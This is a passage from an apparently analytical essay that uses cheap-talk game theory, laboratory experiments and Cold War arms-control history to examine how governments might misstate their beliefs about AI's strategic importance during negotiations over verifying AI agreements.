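The states in these examples were hiding facts about themselves. A belief about AI is partly such a fact, because it determines how tempted a government is to cheat, but it is also an estimate of something that will affect both countries. If one government has watched an unreleased model automate much of a laboratory's research, the other would want to know for its own planning. Two governments therefore have more to gain by pooling evidence about AI than by disclosing how willing they are to fight. Pooling evidence is also riskier, because the most convincing evidence would probably show what a laboratory had achieved and how, which is the kind of secret Japan had to keep, and a rival convinced by it might start to race.

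Statements of belief can also reveal slightly more in verification negotiations than in Fearon's model, because what a government wants depends partly on what it believes. In Fearon's model, B wants A to take as little as possible whether B is strong or weak, so B's statements can't reveal which it is. But a government with little fear of AI does not want unlimited inspection, because reciprocal inspection would require it to open its own data centres.

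### How much of the truth gets through

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel worked out how much information a bare statement can carry. In their model, a speaker knows something that a listener doesn't, and the listener then makes a decision that affects both.

We can apply it here by placing the speaker's belief on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 calls for the lightest checks and 1 for the strictest that anyone would propose. A belief of 0.3 justifies a verification standard of 0.3; it does not mean a 30% chance that AI will be decisive. The listener considers every value equally likely and chooses the standard. It wants the standard to match the speaker's real belief, perhaps because it will accept just enough inspection to keep a worried partner in the agreement. The speaker wants a standard 0.1 stricter than its belief justifies. Each side's loss is the square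 of the distance between the standard and its ideal. Both sides know all of this, but only the speaker knows its belief.

Honest reports of exact beliefs cannot last. If the listener believed the reported numbers, a speaker with a belief of 0.4 would say 0.5 and get exactly what it wanted. The listener would learn to subtract 0.1, the speaker would start adding 0.2, and eventually the numbers would carry no information.

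A vaguer statement can survive. Suppose the speaker says only whether its belief is below or above some cut-off *x*. The listener's best reply is the middle of the range, which is *x*/2 after "below" and (1 + *x*)/2 after "above". For the speaker to be honest on both sides of the cut-off, a speaker exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between the two replies. Its ideal standard, *x* plus its bias *b*, therefore has to lie halfway between them:

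*x* + *b* = ½ [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2], which gives *x* = ½ − 2*b*

With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3. The listener sets a standard of 0.15 after hearing "below 0.3" and 0.65 after hearing "above 0.3". A speaker with a belief of 0.25 would like a standard of 0.35. If it tells the truth, the standard is 0.15, which is 0.2 too loose. If it lies, the standard is 0.65, which is 0.3 too strict, so it tells the truth. The speaker would exaggerate slightly if it could, but having only two messages rules that out.

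The speaker can convey more detail only if the bias is smaller. In *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) shows that in this version of the model, each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias. With a bias of 0.1, three ranges would not fit on the scale, so only two messages are possible. Three messages require a bias below 1/12. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the cut-off falls to zero or lower and the speaker can convey nothing. The last column of the table compares the listener's average squared error with the error if the listener heard nothing and chose 0.5.

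| Speaker's bias | What it can credibly say | Standards the listener sets | Reduction in the listener's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47 | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 | 81% |
| 0.1 | Below or above 0.3 | 0.15, 0.65 | 63% |
| 0.2 | Below or above 0.1 | 0.05, 0.55 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | Nothing | 0.5 | 0% |

A moderately biased rival is therefore worth listening to, as long as the listener treats its statement as a rough category. The statement is most informative when it goes against the rival's interest. If the rival is biased by 0.1 towards strictness, "below 0.3" narrows its belief to 30% of the scale, while "above 0.3" leaves 70%. If a government instead wants checks 0.1 looser than its belief justifies, the cut-off moves to 0.7, and the more informative statement is "above 0.7", which admits that AI is very dangerous.

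The temptation to exaggerate also hurts the speaker. In Wolitzky's formulas, the speaker's average loss is the listener's loss plus the square of the bias. With a bias of 0.1, the speaker's loss is about 0.041, compared with 0.010 if it could commit to telling the exact truth. A government in this position would gain from a way to prove its honesty, through a costly signal or negotiating rules that reward candour.

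All this assumes that the listener knows the speaker's bias. In a real negotiation, it may not even know the direction. A leading state that wants an agreement has reason to overstate its belief, and one that doesn't has reason to understate it. If the listener doesn't know which kind of state it faces, it can't tell whether the claim "AI will be decisive" serves the speaker's interest or goes against it. Even when the bias is small and known, talk may convey no information. If the listener ignores every message, the speaker has no reason to make its messages meaningful, and then the listener is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and two governments that deeply distrust each other could easily get stuck in one.

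Some governments are too biased for the model to help. One that wants the talks to fail will demand the strictest standard whatever it believes, so its statements carry no more information than the announcements in Fearon's model. It might still say something useful about where it wants inspectors. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller wants a sale regardless, so praise for both goods is worthless, but it can credibly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds. Similarly, a government that always wants more inspection might be believed when it says that it fears hidden clusters more than the misuse of declared data centres. Wolitzky warns that such results may be fragile, because any small private preference could sway a speaker who is otherwise indifferent between messages. For example, a government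 that hoped to learn trade secrets inside declared data centres would say it feared their misuse more, even if it was more afraid of hidden clusters.

### Speaking to several audiences at once

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a speaker who knows which of two situations is real and faces two listeners who don't. When speaking privately to one listener, the speaker can be believed only if it has no reason to lie in either situation. In public, whether it has a reason to lie depends on its total gains and losses with both listeners.

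Suppose a government believes either that AI will be decisive or that it will be an ordinary technology, and makes a statement that both its legislature and its rival hear. If it says AI will be decisive, the legislature votes for more money, which raises the government's payoff by 5 if AI really will be decisive and by 2 if not. The rival speeds up its own programme or prepares for sabotage, which lowers the government's payoff by 3 in either case. If the government spoke to each privately, it would always say "decisive" to the legislature and "ordinary" to the rival, so neither would learn anything.

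In public, the government tells the truth. If it believes AI will be decisive, it gains 5 and loses 3 by saying so. If it doesn't, it would gain only 2 by saying so and still lose 3. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, because each audience removes the temptation to lie to the other. In this example, this discipline works only if the loss from alarming the rival is between 2 and 5. Above 5, the government publicly denies that AI will be decisive, whatever it believes, and below 2 it always claims that AI will be.

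A second audience can also stop a speaker from being honest with the first. A government may have good reason to tell its close allies and its AI companies what it thinks, because it wants the allies to prepare properly and the companies to build the right number of data centres. But if the rival can also hear, and alarming it would do the government serious harm, the government will call AI ordinary. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. They suggest that if every statement in a treaty negotiation were public, the negotiation might be reduced to "vacuous posturing".

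In their model, a speaker who would be honest with each listener separately would also be honest with both together. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, a master's thesis, finds that this need not hold when there are three possible truths instead of two. Governments can hold more than two views of AI, so honest private talks do not guarantee honest public ones. Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, ran a laboratory version and found that adding an audience changed the communication between the speaker and a listener. Negotiators therefore can't assume that a rival is always franker in private or more truthful in public, because that depends on who else is listening and what those listeners would do.

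A government may also prefer to reveal nothing. Farrell and Gibbons imagine a boss with two candidates for one promotion, who keeps both by not saying which will get it. Similarly, a legislature might fund AI unless told that AI is ordinary, while a rival might stay calm unless told that AI is decisive. By staying vague, the government in the example would get the funding without alarming its rival. Its payoff would be 5 instead of 2 if it believes AI will be decisive, and 2 instead of 0 if it doesn't. Vague official language about AI is therefore only weak evidence that a government hasn't made up its mind.

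### When a true statement changes nobody's mind

In all these models the speaker knows something that the listener does not. Governments can also disagree about what the same evidence shows, because their priors, the beliefs they held before seeing it, may be far apart.

Suppose two governments learn that an AI system has greatly sped up a laboratory's research. They agree that this is three times as likely if AI will be decisive as if it won't. One government started at a 50% chance of a decisive outcome and moves to 75%. The other started at 1% and moves to about 3%. With the payoffs in the first table, deterring the first government from cheating would take a 95% chance of detection, while about 50% would be enough for the second. If the first government truthfully says "75%", the second has no reason to change its own estimate, because it has already taken the evidence into account and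 attributes the remaining difference to a starting estimate it doesn't share.

The second government will still want to inspect the first more closely, so honesty can bring a government more scrutiny without persuading anyone. The second government may also not believe that the disagreement is sincere. If it thinks the evidence clearly points to 3%, it may find it more plausible that the first government is bluffing than that a serious government believes 75%.

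In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people with the same priors cannot "agree to disagree". If each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, the two estimates must be equal. Each person's estimate is evidence for the other, since someone who says 75% must have seen something to justify it. Fearon cites this result and accepts the assumption behind it, that rational people with identical information reach identical conclusions. He grants that military analysts with the same information might disagree about what a new technology will do, because the world is complicated. But he attributes this to bounded rationality, the limits on people's ability to reason through hard problems, so he excludes it from his strictly rational explanation of war.

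That leaves out honest disagreement, which may be the most common case for AI. Even the AI Futures Project's members, who shared far more evidence than Washington and Beijing do, disagreed about covert projects.

Political scientists disagree about whether conflicting estimates can cause a war. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength, a theory now called mutual optimism. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, object that rational states would not fight for this reason if war is known to be wasteful and happens only when both prefer it to a settlement. As in Aumann's argument, each side's willingness to fight should make the other less confident. Fey and Ramsay also show that leaders who make mistakes in processing information behave like rational leaders with different priors, and that war can happen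 in some of these cases.

Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that the original argument unrealistically lets one state impose peace on an opponent that prefers war. They argue that in standard bargaining models, optimism can lead to war because a state knowingly risks war to demand more or to show that it is serious. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay, the original critics, use models in which either side can start a war. They find that war and mutual optimism can each occur without the other.

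Slantchev and Tarar's objection applies well to an AI race, because a government can start racing or sabotage a rival without anyone's consent. If two governments each expect to win, neither can hold the other to a pause. But a verification agreement needs both governments' consent, so the reasoning in Fey and Ramsay's first paper is useful there. A government should consider why its rival readily accepts light checks, since the rival may think that AI matters little or may be planning to cheat.

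Negotiators could test whether missing information explains their disagreement by giving both sides' experts the same evidence. If the experts' estimates converge, at least one side had been missing information. If the estimates still differ, more disclosure probably won't help, and the negotiators will need a standard that both governments can accept without agreeing about AI. The test is imperfect because a government that wants to hide its belief can tell its experts not to change their estimates.

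### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments can test these theories because the experimenter knows the truth and sets the speaker's bias. Cai and Wang (2003) ran three main sessions for *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, each with 28 to 32 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In every round, a computer showed the sender a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9). The sender sent the receiver a message about it, and the receiver then chose a number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the secret number, and the sender earned most if the receiver overshot it by a set amount that both knew. No two people played each other twice.

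The table lists the correlations Cai and Wang found beside those predicted for the most informative equilibrium. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Overshoot the sender wanted | Truth and message: predicted | Truth and message: actual | Truth and receiver's choice: predicted | Truth and receiver's choice: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
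| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

As the theory predicts, messages became less informative as interests diverged. But except when the bias was smallest, senders revealed more of the truth than the theory predicts. Even with a bias of 4, messages carried some information, when in theory they should have carried none. When a sender reported a 5, for example, the secret number averaged 3.25, so senders typically exaggerated, and a careful receiver could have partly corrected for it.

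Most receivers were too trusting. With an overshoot of 4, a receiver who ignored every message and always chose 5 could expect about 72 points a round. The actual receivers averaged about 66, while senders earned about 37 instead of the predicted 29. Senders were more honest than the theory predicted, but this did not protect the receivers who trusted them. Practice did not bring play into line with the theory either, even in a session of 31 rounds.

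Diplomats use words, and a richer language might have allowed the vague but honest statements that the theory predicts. *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) tested this with 74 people at the University of Pittsburgh. Some senders could only pick a number, while others could write freely. Free text moved play further from the theory. The correlation between the truth and the receiver's choice was 0.64 with text and 0.47 with numbers. Senders gained more from free text than receivers did, mainly when the interests of the two were furthest apart.

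Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, give two main explanations for why people tell the truth more often than theory predicts. People may come to the experiment already preferring honesty, or they may not think far enough ahead about how others will respond. Cai and Wang's results fit the second explanation fairly well, since they could sort about three quarters of their subjects into types such as senders who always told the truth, senders who named the number they wanted chosen, and receivers who believed everything. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar excess truth-telling in Taiwan, but behaviour moved closer to the theory when they simplified the game.

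Neither explanation gives much reason to expect the same from governments. A student may dislike lying to a stranger over a few dollars, but an official can see it as a duty to mislead a rival about a possible decisive weapon. Governments also have staff whose job is to work out how the other side will read a statement. But a negotiation over AI would be far more complicated than any of these games, and the results of the simpler game in Taiwan suggest that complexity leaves more room for unplanned honesty. Many people also handle an official position, and some of them may reveal the truth by accident.

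Cai and Wang's subjects also got feedback that governments may not. They saw the secret number after every round, so a receiver knew at once if the message had been a lie. Fearon notes that announcements can become credible when states deal with each other often enough, in similar enough situations, to build reputations. A government has little chance to build one through its claims about AI takeoff, since its rival may never learn what it really believed. Cai and Wang's receivers lost points by trusting too much, but a government's mistake may be to trust too little, as when German leaders in July 1914 took a true warning for a bluff.

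## Have states misrepresented how much a weapon mattered in earlier arms talks?

The arms talks of 1946 to 1991 include several cases in which historians can compare what a government said about a weapon with what its officials wrote in private or did at the time. In each case, the government took a position on how much a weapon, or a secret violation, would matter.

A government that asks for more than it would settle for is engaged in ordinary bargaining, though it comes close to misrepresentation when it insists that nothing less could keep it safe. A self-serving proposal doesn't prove dishonesty either, because an official who wants an advantage may sincerely believe everything he says about the weapon. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) describes governments that entered arms talks to disarm, to make deterrence more stable or to gain an advantage over a dangerous rival, often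 through the same agreement.

### Stalin dismisses the atomic bomb

In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan for the international control of atomic energy to a United Nations commission. The Soviet Union replied five days later with its own proposal. Only the United States had atomic bombs, and in September the journalist Alexander Werth asked Stalin in writing whether this monopoly was one of the main threats to peace. According to the American embassy's translation, cabled to Washington in *The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Durbrow) to the Secretary of State* (Durbrow, 1946), Stalin replied that certain politicians took the bomb too seriously. He said that atomic bombs were "designed to frighten the weak-nerved" and could not decide a war. He conceded that the monopoly was a threat, but said that it could not last long and that a ban on using the bomb would come.

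In the same interview, Stalin accused Western officials of exaggerating the danger of a new war. He said they did it to frighten naive partners into concessions and to protect their military budgets, two of the motives for overstating described earlier.

Stalin had launched a crash programme to build his own bomb a year earlier, in August 1945, according to Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a commentary on papers from his files. He is unlikely to have done that if he thought the bomb unimportant, so he probably took it more seriously than he let on. His narrower claim may still have been sincere. He could have thought that the small American stockpile of 1946 would not defeat the Soviet Union, and have wanted his own bombs because he expected that stockpile to grow.

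The commentary also says that Stalin played the bomb down to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. A government that admits it is frightened invites demands for concessions. This motive differs from wanting to catch up quietly, because it applies even when everyone knows the weaker state is trying to catch up.

Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov undercut this message on 29 October, five weeks after the interview appeared, when he told the UN General Assembly that banning atomic weapons was the most important task in arms reduction. He also warned that one side's atomic bombs might meet "atomic bombs, and perhaps something else" on the other. The Soviet Union was now describing the bomb both as overrated and as the first weapon to ban. Stalin had been inconsistent about war as well. In a sombre speech in February 1946, according to the historian Holloway, he said in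 essence that war was inevitable as long as imperialism existed. The speech accompanied a policy of investing in heavy industry, rockets, radar and the atomic bomb. Seven months later he told Werth that there was no real danger of a new war. The most likely explanation is that he wanted Soviet citizens to accept sacrifices and foreigners to feel calm.

The Soviet position on inspection is better evidence of insincerity than the remark about the weak-nerved. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, complained that his side looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Later that month, in an exchange with an American news agency chief, Stalin stood by his answer to Werth, truthfully denied having a bomb and, according to the Wilson Center commentary, called strict international control necessary. In November Molotov reported that the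 Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for omitting control, and suggested adding a call for special inspection bodies, which Stalin approved within two days. The commentary warns that this attention to wording does not mean that either man thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Andrei Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet proposal, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building a bomb.

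The Gisborne Herald's *Stalin's Reassuring Observations* (1946) reported that diplomatic observers in London thought the interview was the most reassuring statement on foreign affairs since the war. Time's *The Loaded-Answer Man* reviewed five such exchanges and concluded that Stalin had slanted his answers to seem peace-loving, especially when Western rearmament had reached a critical point.

But American officials knew about the Soviet programme. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Energy Department, quotes an analysis by the embassy in Moscow mentioning a "gigantic atomic research project". It calls the UN debate one in name only and says neither side showed any inclination to move for six months. In December the commission backed Baruch's proposals with ten votes, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan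 from taking effect. Stalin's dismissal of the bomb can't have made much difference to the result. If Gromyko was right, Stalin would not have given up his programme whatever he said about it, and he assumed that President Truman would not give up American bombs either.

### Three inspections or seven

The nuclear test-ban talks that began in 1958 depended on how much uncertainty governments would accept. Seismographs could detect underground explosions but not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States and Britain wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union accepted that extra information would help, but said that visits should be voluntary. Coe and Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, quote the Soviet argument that compulsory visits would gather information irrelevant to a test ban, "in short, espionage". By early 1963 the two sides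 had moved closer, with the Soviet Union offering three inspections a year and the United States and Britain asking for seven, but they got no further.

The difference between three and seven visits could have mattered. Suppose that 50 tremors a year remain unexplained, that five of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random. Three visits would find at least one test 28% of the time, and seven would do so 55% of the time. If getting caught carries a penalty of 8 units, as in the earlier table, three visits would deter a state that expected to gain up to about 3 units from its tests, and seven would deter one that expected to gain up to nearly 10. These figures are invented, and real inspectors would pick the most suspicious tremors. Still, the example shows that choosing between three and seven visits required a view on how much a few secret tests were worth to the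 state carrying them out.

Coe and Vaynman interpret the Cold War quarrels between American hawks and doves as disagreements about how likely Soviet cheating was and how much it would matter militarily. Doves could therefore accept less intrusive monitoring than hawks. A similar split over AI would divide officials who think one illegal training run could be decisive from those who think it would merely be annoying. In such a dispute, the two sides can demand different levels of inspection without either lying, because their beliefs differ.

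The Soviet objection to inspections also seems to have been largely sincere. According to a top-secret 1963 paper for the American arms control agency, Moscow's main worry was military, since access to Soviet territory might give the Americans new targets for a first strike. It also worried, to a lesser degree, about a foreign authority working on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union did not reject all inspections. It had accepted on-site inspections in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, where they put none of its military secrets at risk. Allan Krass, writing for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI in 1985, found little reason to doubt that the Americans really saw a promise to disarm without adequate control as an empty gesture, or that the Soviets really saw monitoring without disarmament as spying.

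Sincere governments can still use technical doubt selectively. A state could try to hide a nuclear test by cavity decoupling, which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. Daley describes how both opponents and supporters of a test ban used this possibility in their arguments. The effect was real, but its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about the geology, the digging, whether the cavity would contain the explosion, and what other traces the work would leave. Opponents could choose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and reject a ban if any chance of evasion remained. Supporters could stress how difficult the scheme would be and what a cheat would suffer if caught. Both camps made technical claims, but the science did not dictate the standard either one preferred.

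Daley takes this reading from the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, who treats the adequacy of verification as a political judgment. In her doctoral thesis, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990), Gallagher argues that participants use arguments about verification to promote the security outcome they want. Her later book, *The Politics of Verification*, follows the talks from Eisenhower to Clinton. In it, she finds that the assumptions about verification that dominated American policy shaped the domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreement on serious test limits.

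This makes misrepresentation hard to identify. An opponent who dwells on cavities may be exaggerating a risk he privately discounts or may really fear it, and he will cite the same physics either way. Daley expects the same contest over limits on AI training, where some objections will expose real defects and others will be killer amendments presented as engineering requirements. He writes that the advantage lies with whoever can describe every hypothetical evasion as proof that nobody can verify the agreement.

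The test-ban talks never settled the number of inspections. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive checks. The deadlock may also have affected talks on other weapons. Chayes (2021), in *Arms Control and Verification*, connects the failure to agree on test-ban inspections with the failure of talks on verifying chemical and biological weapons, for which remote sensors were even less useful.

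### Asking for inspections one would refuse

In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze both superpowers' missiles, bombers and missile defences at their current levels, with extensive on-site inspections. The Soviet Union refused the inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman's sources, one senior American official later said that mutual inspection was no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians. American officials had concluded in private that letting inspectors into the relevant factories was not in their country's interest. But they couldn't see how to confirm Soviet compliance without such inspections, so no deal was possible.

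Coe and Vaynman also cite a study by Rose Gottemoeller, later a senior American arms control official, for the claim that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would have thought unsafe for itself. It was confident that Moscow would refuse, which would give the United States the "moral high ground". Such an offer misrepresents a state's willingness to be inspected, and may also overstate the danger of cheating if the government says it can't be safe without the inspections. But the 1964 records suggest that Washington did believe checks were necessary, even though its offer to undergo them was insincere.

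American behaviour a few years later supports that reading. Spy satellites could by then count Soviet missile silos, and in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks the United States dropped its demand for inspectors. The negotiators also limited launchers rather than missiles, because satellites could see launchers. A government that had used verification only as an excuse would then have needed a new objection, but the United States signed in 1972.

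The best-known withdrawn demand is the United States' request for inspections "anytime, anywhere" in the talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), which would have given inspectors almost unrestricted access to any site connected with missiles. Satellites could not count the missiles reliably because they moved on mobile launchers, sometimes at night. The treaty of December 1987 abolished the land-based missiles of this class, including Soviet missiles that could reach much of Europe and American ones that could hit Moscow within minutes.

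The date of the demand is less clear than most retellings suggest. Coe and Vaynman place it in the first round of talks, between 1980 and 1983, but their source is a newspaper article from March 1987. According to its headline, a treaty could let "sanctioned spies" see American weapons plants, so the demand probably still stood then, late in the second round.

The Soviet position on inspections had begun to shift by 1986. In August of that year the Politburo's political members overruled the head of the General Staff, who opposed inspections of conventional forces. In April 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, personally proposed highly intrusive verification of an INF treaty to the American secretary of state. His chief negotiator pointed out that the Americans wanted inspectors only at the gates of missile factories, while the Soviet Union would let them inside.

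As a treaty became likely, officials in Washington began to argue about letting Soviet inspectors into American plants, where they might learn about stealth technology and radar. The CIA advised giving up on-site inspections. Critics called the original inspection demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal factory. Less than a month before the talks ended, the United States was still asking to exempt some of its own sites. The final treaty allowed several kinds of inspection, some at short notice, and continuous monitoring at the gates of one factory on each side.

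The dates only partly support the idea that Moscow called a bluff. The Pentagon had asked a government laboratory in late 1983 for ways to monitor factory exits, and American negotiators started to focus on limited inspections in 1986, before Gorbachev's offer. Better instruments may have persuaded the negotiators that they could accept less inspection. Jack Mendelson, an arms control specialist, offered a simpler explanation in 1987, that the administration had been slow to notice that inspections would apply to the United States too. If he was right, the demand began as a mistake. Whatever the cause, the Americans had asked for more than they needed, since they accepted a treaty under which they knew the Soviet Union could hide some violations.

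The chemical weapons talks show disagreement inside one government more clearly. When American officials were preparing a draft treaty in March 1984, the Defense Department wanted it to demand "unimpeded" access to all military and government-owned facilities. The intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department objected that the country should not "table proposals it cannot itself accept". The draft that Vice President George Bush presented in Geneva that April still demanded sweeping inspections. The Soviet Union, which had long insisted that inspections be voluntary, moved towards accepting them from the mid-1980s, and in 1991 the United States retreated to a version that let a state protect sensitive sites. The American government therefore had no single view of its proposal in 1984. The Defense Department may have meant it seriously, or expected the Soviets to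 refuse, while others knew that the United States could not accept it either.

The Soviet argument about espionage was not entirely straightforward either. In the Politburo debate of August 1986, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, warned that inspectors in Europe would see weak and disorganised Soviet divisions, which he called "all that shame". Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that resistance to inspections had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". He meant mainly weaknesses that embarrassed Soviet leaders, rather than ones an enemy could exploit. A government may therefore refuse inspection even if it does not want to cheat and has no important secrets. The managers of an AI programme that had fallen well short of their government's boasts would have the same motive to refuse.

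### Faking a missile-defence success

In March 1983, President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative, or Star Wars, which aimed to shoot down Soviet missiles before they reached the United States. The Army was already testing one possible method. The Eagle's *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an Army account, describes an interceptor that used an infrared sensor to steer towards a mock warhead over the Pacific, opened a metal net about four metres wide, and destroyed the warhead by colliding with it. Earlier American interceptors had carried nuclear explosives because they could not aim well enough to hit a warhead directly. The new interceptor missed its target in the first three tests and hit it in the fourth, on 10 June 1984.

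GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), a report by the US Congress's auditors, confirmed that the Defense Department had a plan to make near misses look like hits. According to an Associated Press story in Stars and Stripes (1994), officials put explosives on the target so that it would blow up even if the interceptor missed. The story quotes the auditors as saying the plan was meant to affect Soviet perceptions of American missile defence, Soviet spending on countermeasures, and arms control negotiations. The interceptor missed by too much for the trick to fool anyone. GAO's summary says the plan covered the first two tests, in 1983, and was dropped before the third, but the news story says it lasted into 1984.

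In 1993 four former officials made a more serious accusation, which the New York Times published and the Los Angeles Times summarized in *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*. They said that officials had rigged the successful fourth test too, and that the deception had misled Congress as well as the Soviet Union. GAO found instead that the interceptor had guided itself with its own sensor and had destroyed the target by collision, not with an explosive charge. But officials had made the target easier for the sensor to detect, and they did not tell Congress about this or about the deception plan. Senator David Pryor, who had asked for the investigation, remained convinced that the changes to the target were part of a pattern of deception. The Army's account of the affair reports that the test was not rigged but leaves out the deception plan.

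This is the clearest of these cases of intended misrepresentation, because GAO found both the plan and its purpose in official records. The lie was about what a machine could do, and the planners hoped it would change how important Soviet leaders thought missile defence was. A government could do the same with AI by staging a demonstration, and would probably find it easier, because outsiders can't see how much help a model had the way they can see a missile miss.

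Officials may also have exaggerated more openly. Aviation Week (1992) reported that congressional investigators had accused the programme's leaders of overstating the results of four out of seven key flight experiments. The officials disputed most of the charges. Congress and Moscow would have heard the officials' claims about the experiments at the same time, so even if the claims were false, it would be hard to say which audience they were for.

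The former officials also said the deception had led the Soviet Union to spend tens of billions of dollars on countermeasures. Soviet records make that doubtful. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the Soviet defence industry. A Soviet commission on lasers and similar weapons concluded that even prototypes were unlikely before about 2000. The defence industry proposed a large programme anyway, and the leadership approved it in July 1985. Most of its projects had begun before then, some in the 1970s. Podvig suggests that the industry used the American announcement to advance its own work.

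Podvig also finds that the programme made arms control harder. Soviet negotiators believed that they could not cut offensive missiles while American defences remained unlimited. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986 they offered large concessions, then withdrew them when the United States refused to limit missile defence. A year later they dropped their demand for such limits and signed the INF treaty. Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* puts more weight on the Soviet reaction. It describes how negotiators kept linking arms control to Star Wars, although Soviet scientists had quickly pointed out that it would be costly and difficult. The two accounts are compatible, because political leaders can worry about a weapon that their scientists doubt, and an arms industry has little reason to reassure them. If a government exaggerates its AI capabilities, the rival's companies and ministries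 might repeat the claim to win funding, which would make the rival less likely to slow down.

### The renunciation of biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons. The renunciation was genuine. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended the ban to every country that joined, including the Soviet Union, which secretly ran a programme that Coe and Vaynman's sources describe as enormous. A common explanation is that Soviet officials thought the American announcement was a cover for secret work. If so, the announcement was another true statement that failed to persuade, like the Russian warning of July 1914.

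The Soviet programme does not prove this. If Soviet leaders believed the Americans had really stopped, they would also have had a reason to continue, because they could expect their country to be the only superpower with such weapons. Believing a rival's renunciation can therefore raise *G*, the gain from cheating. Only records of what Soviet leaders thought about American laboratories could show which explanation is right, and Coe and Vaynman note that internal Soviet discussions of arms control are not readily available.

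The United States took a very different attitude to verifying the convention than to verifying a test ban. The Senate ratified the convention even though officials had judged throughout the negotiations that it would be hard to verify (The Foreign Service Journal, 2009). Washington had just given up these weapons voluntarily, which suggests that it saw little military value in them, and a weapon of little value seems to need little checking. But a government decides whether to cheat by its own estimate of a weapon's value, and Moscow's estimate was evidently much higher. The United States made the mistake of basing a verification standard on its own belief, though no one has shown that either side's negotiators misrepresented how much the weapon mattered. A government that sincerely regards AI as an ordinary technology could make the same mistake.

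Detection was also slow. An outbreak of anthrax near a Soviet military laboratory at Sverdlovsk in 1979 raised suspicion in the West, but Chayes writes that its cause remained a mystery until relations thawed and Soviet information became easier to get. Even after the programme came to light, the United States opposed stricter monitoring in 1991, mainly to protect its own research into defences against biological attack. That research was legal, but a suspicious Russian official could have taken the opposition as a sign that the Americans were hiding weapons.

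### Deceptions that nobody has found

These cases became known through events that a deceptive government would try to prevent. Former officials talked to reporters about the missile tests, a senator then asked for an investigation, and historians found Molotov's cables and Kataev's notes in the archives of the collapsed Soviet Union. A successful deception that left no paper trail and embarrassed nobody would be missing from the record, so the failure of the known lies is weak evidence that lying fails. Honest statements that rivals believed are probably missing too, because they caused no dispute for historians to investigate. The cases show that governments have planned deceptions and offered inspections they did not want, but negotiators can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

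The earlier cases also come from a period when governments owned or paid for nearly all the important work. Private companies now build the most advanced AI, and officials learn much of what they believe about it from people who are selling products and raising money, so a government might repeat a company's exaggeration in good faith. The companies also make it harder for a government to maintain a lie, because their staff change jobs and their executives make public predictions that a rival can compare with the government's claims. Daley points out that laboratories, cloud providers and chip manufacturers would carry out much of any agreement, and that each has its own secrets and incentives. By contrast, the split in Washington over the chemical weapons draft involved a handful of agencies, all answerable to one president.

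When Stalin called the atomic bomb overrated in 1946, listeners could check his claim against what it had done to Hiroshima. Nobody has seen AI produce a decisive advantage. In that respect AI is more like missile defence in 1983, when governments had to react to a weapon that did not yet work and might never work.

AI also changes faster than any of these weapons did. A government that called it ordinary in January and decisive in December might have lied one of those times, or might have changed its mind after seeing a new model. Stalin's views on war changed within seven months with no comparable discovery to explain the change. Exposing a lie would also come too late to help. GAO reported on the missile tests ten years after the last of them, and Gromyko gave his judgment of Stalin after forty years.

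## What do the United States and China say about AI's importance, and what does each suspect?

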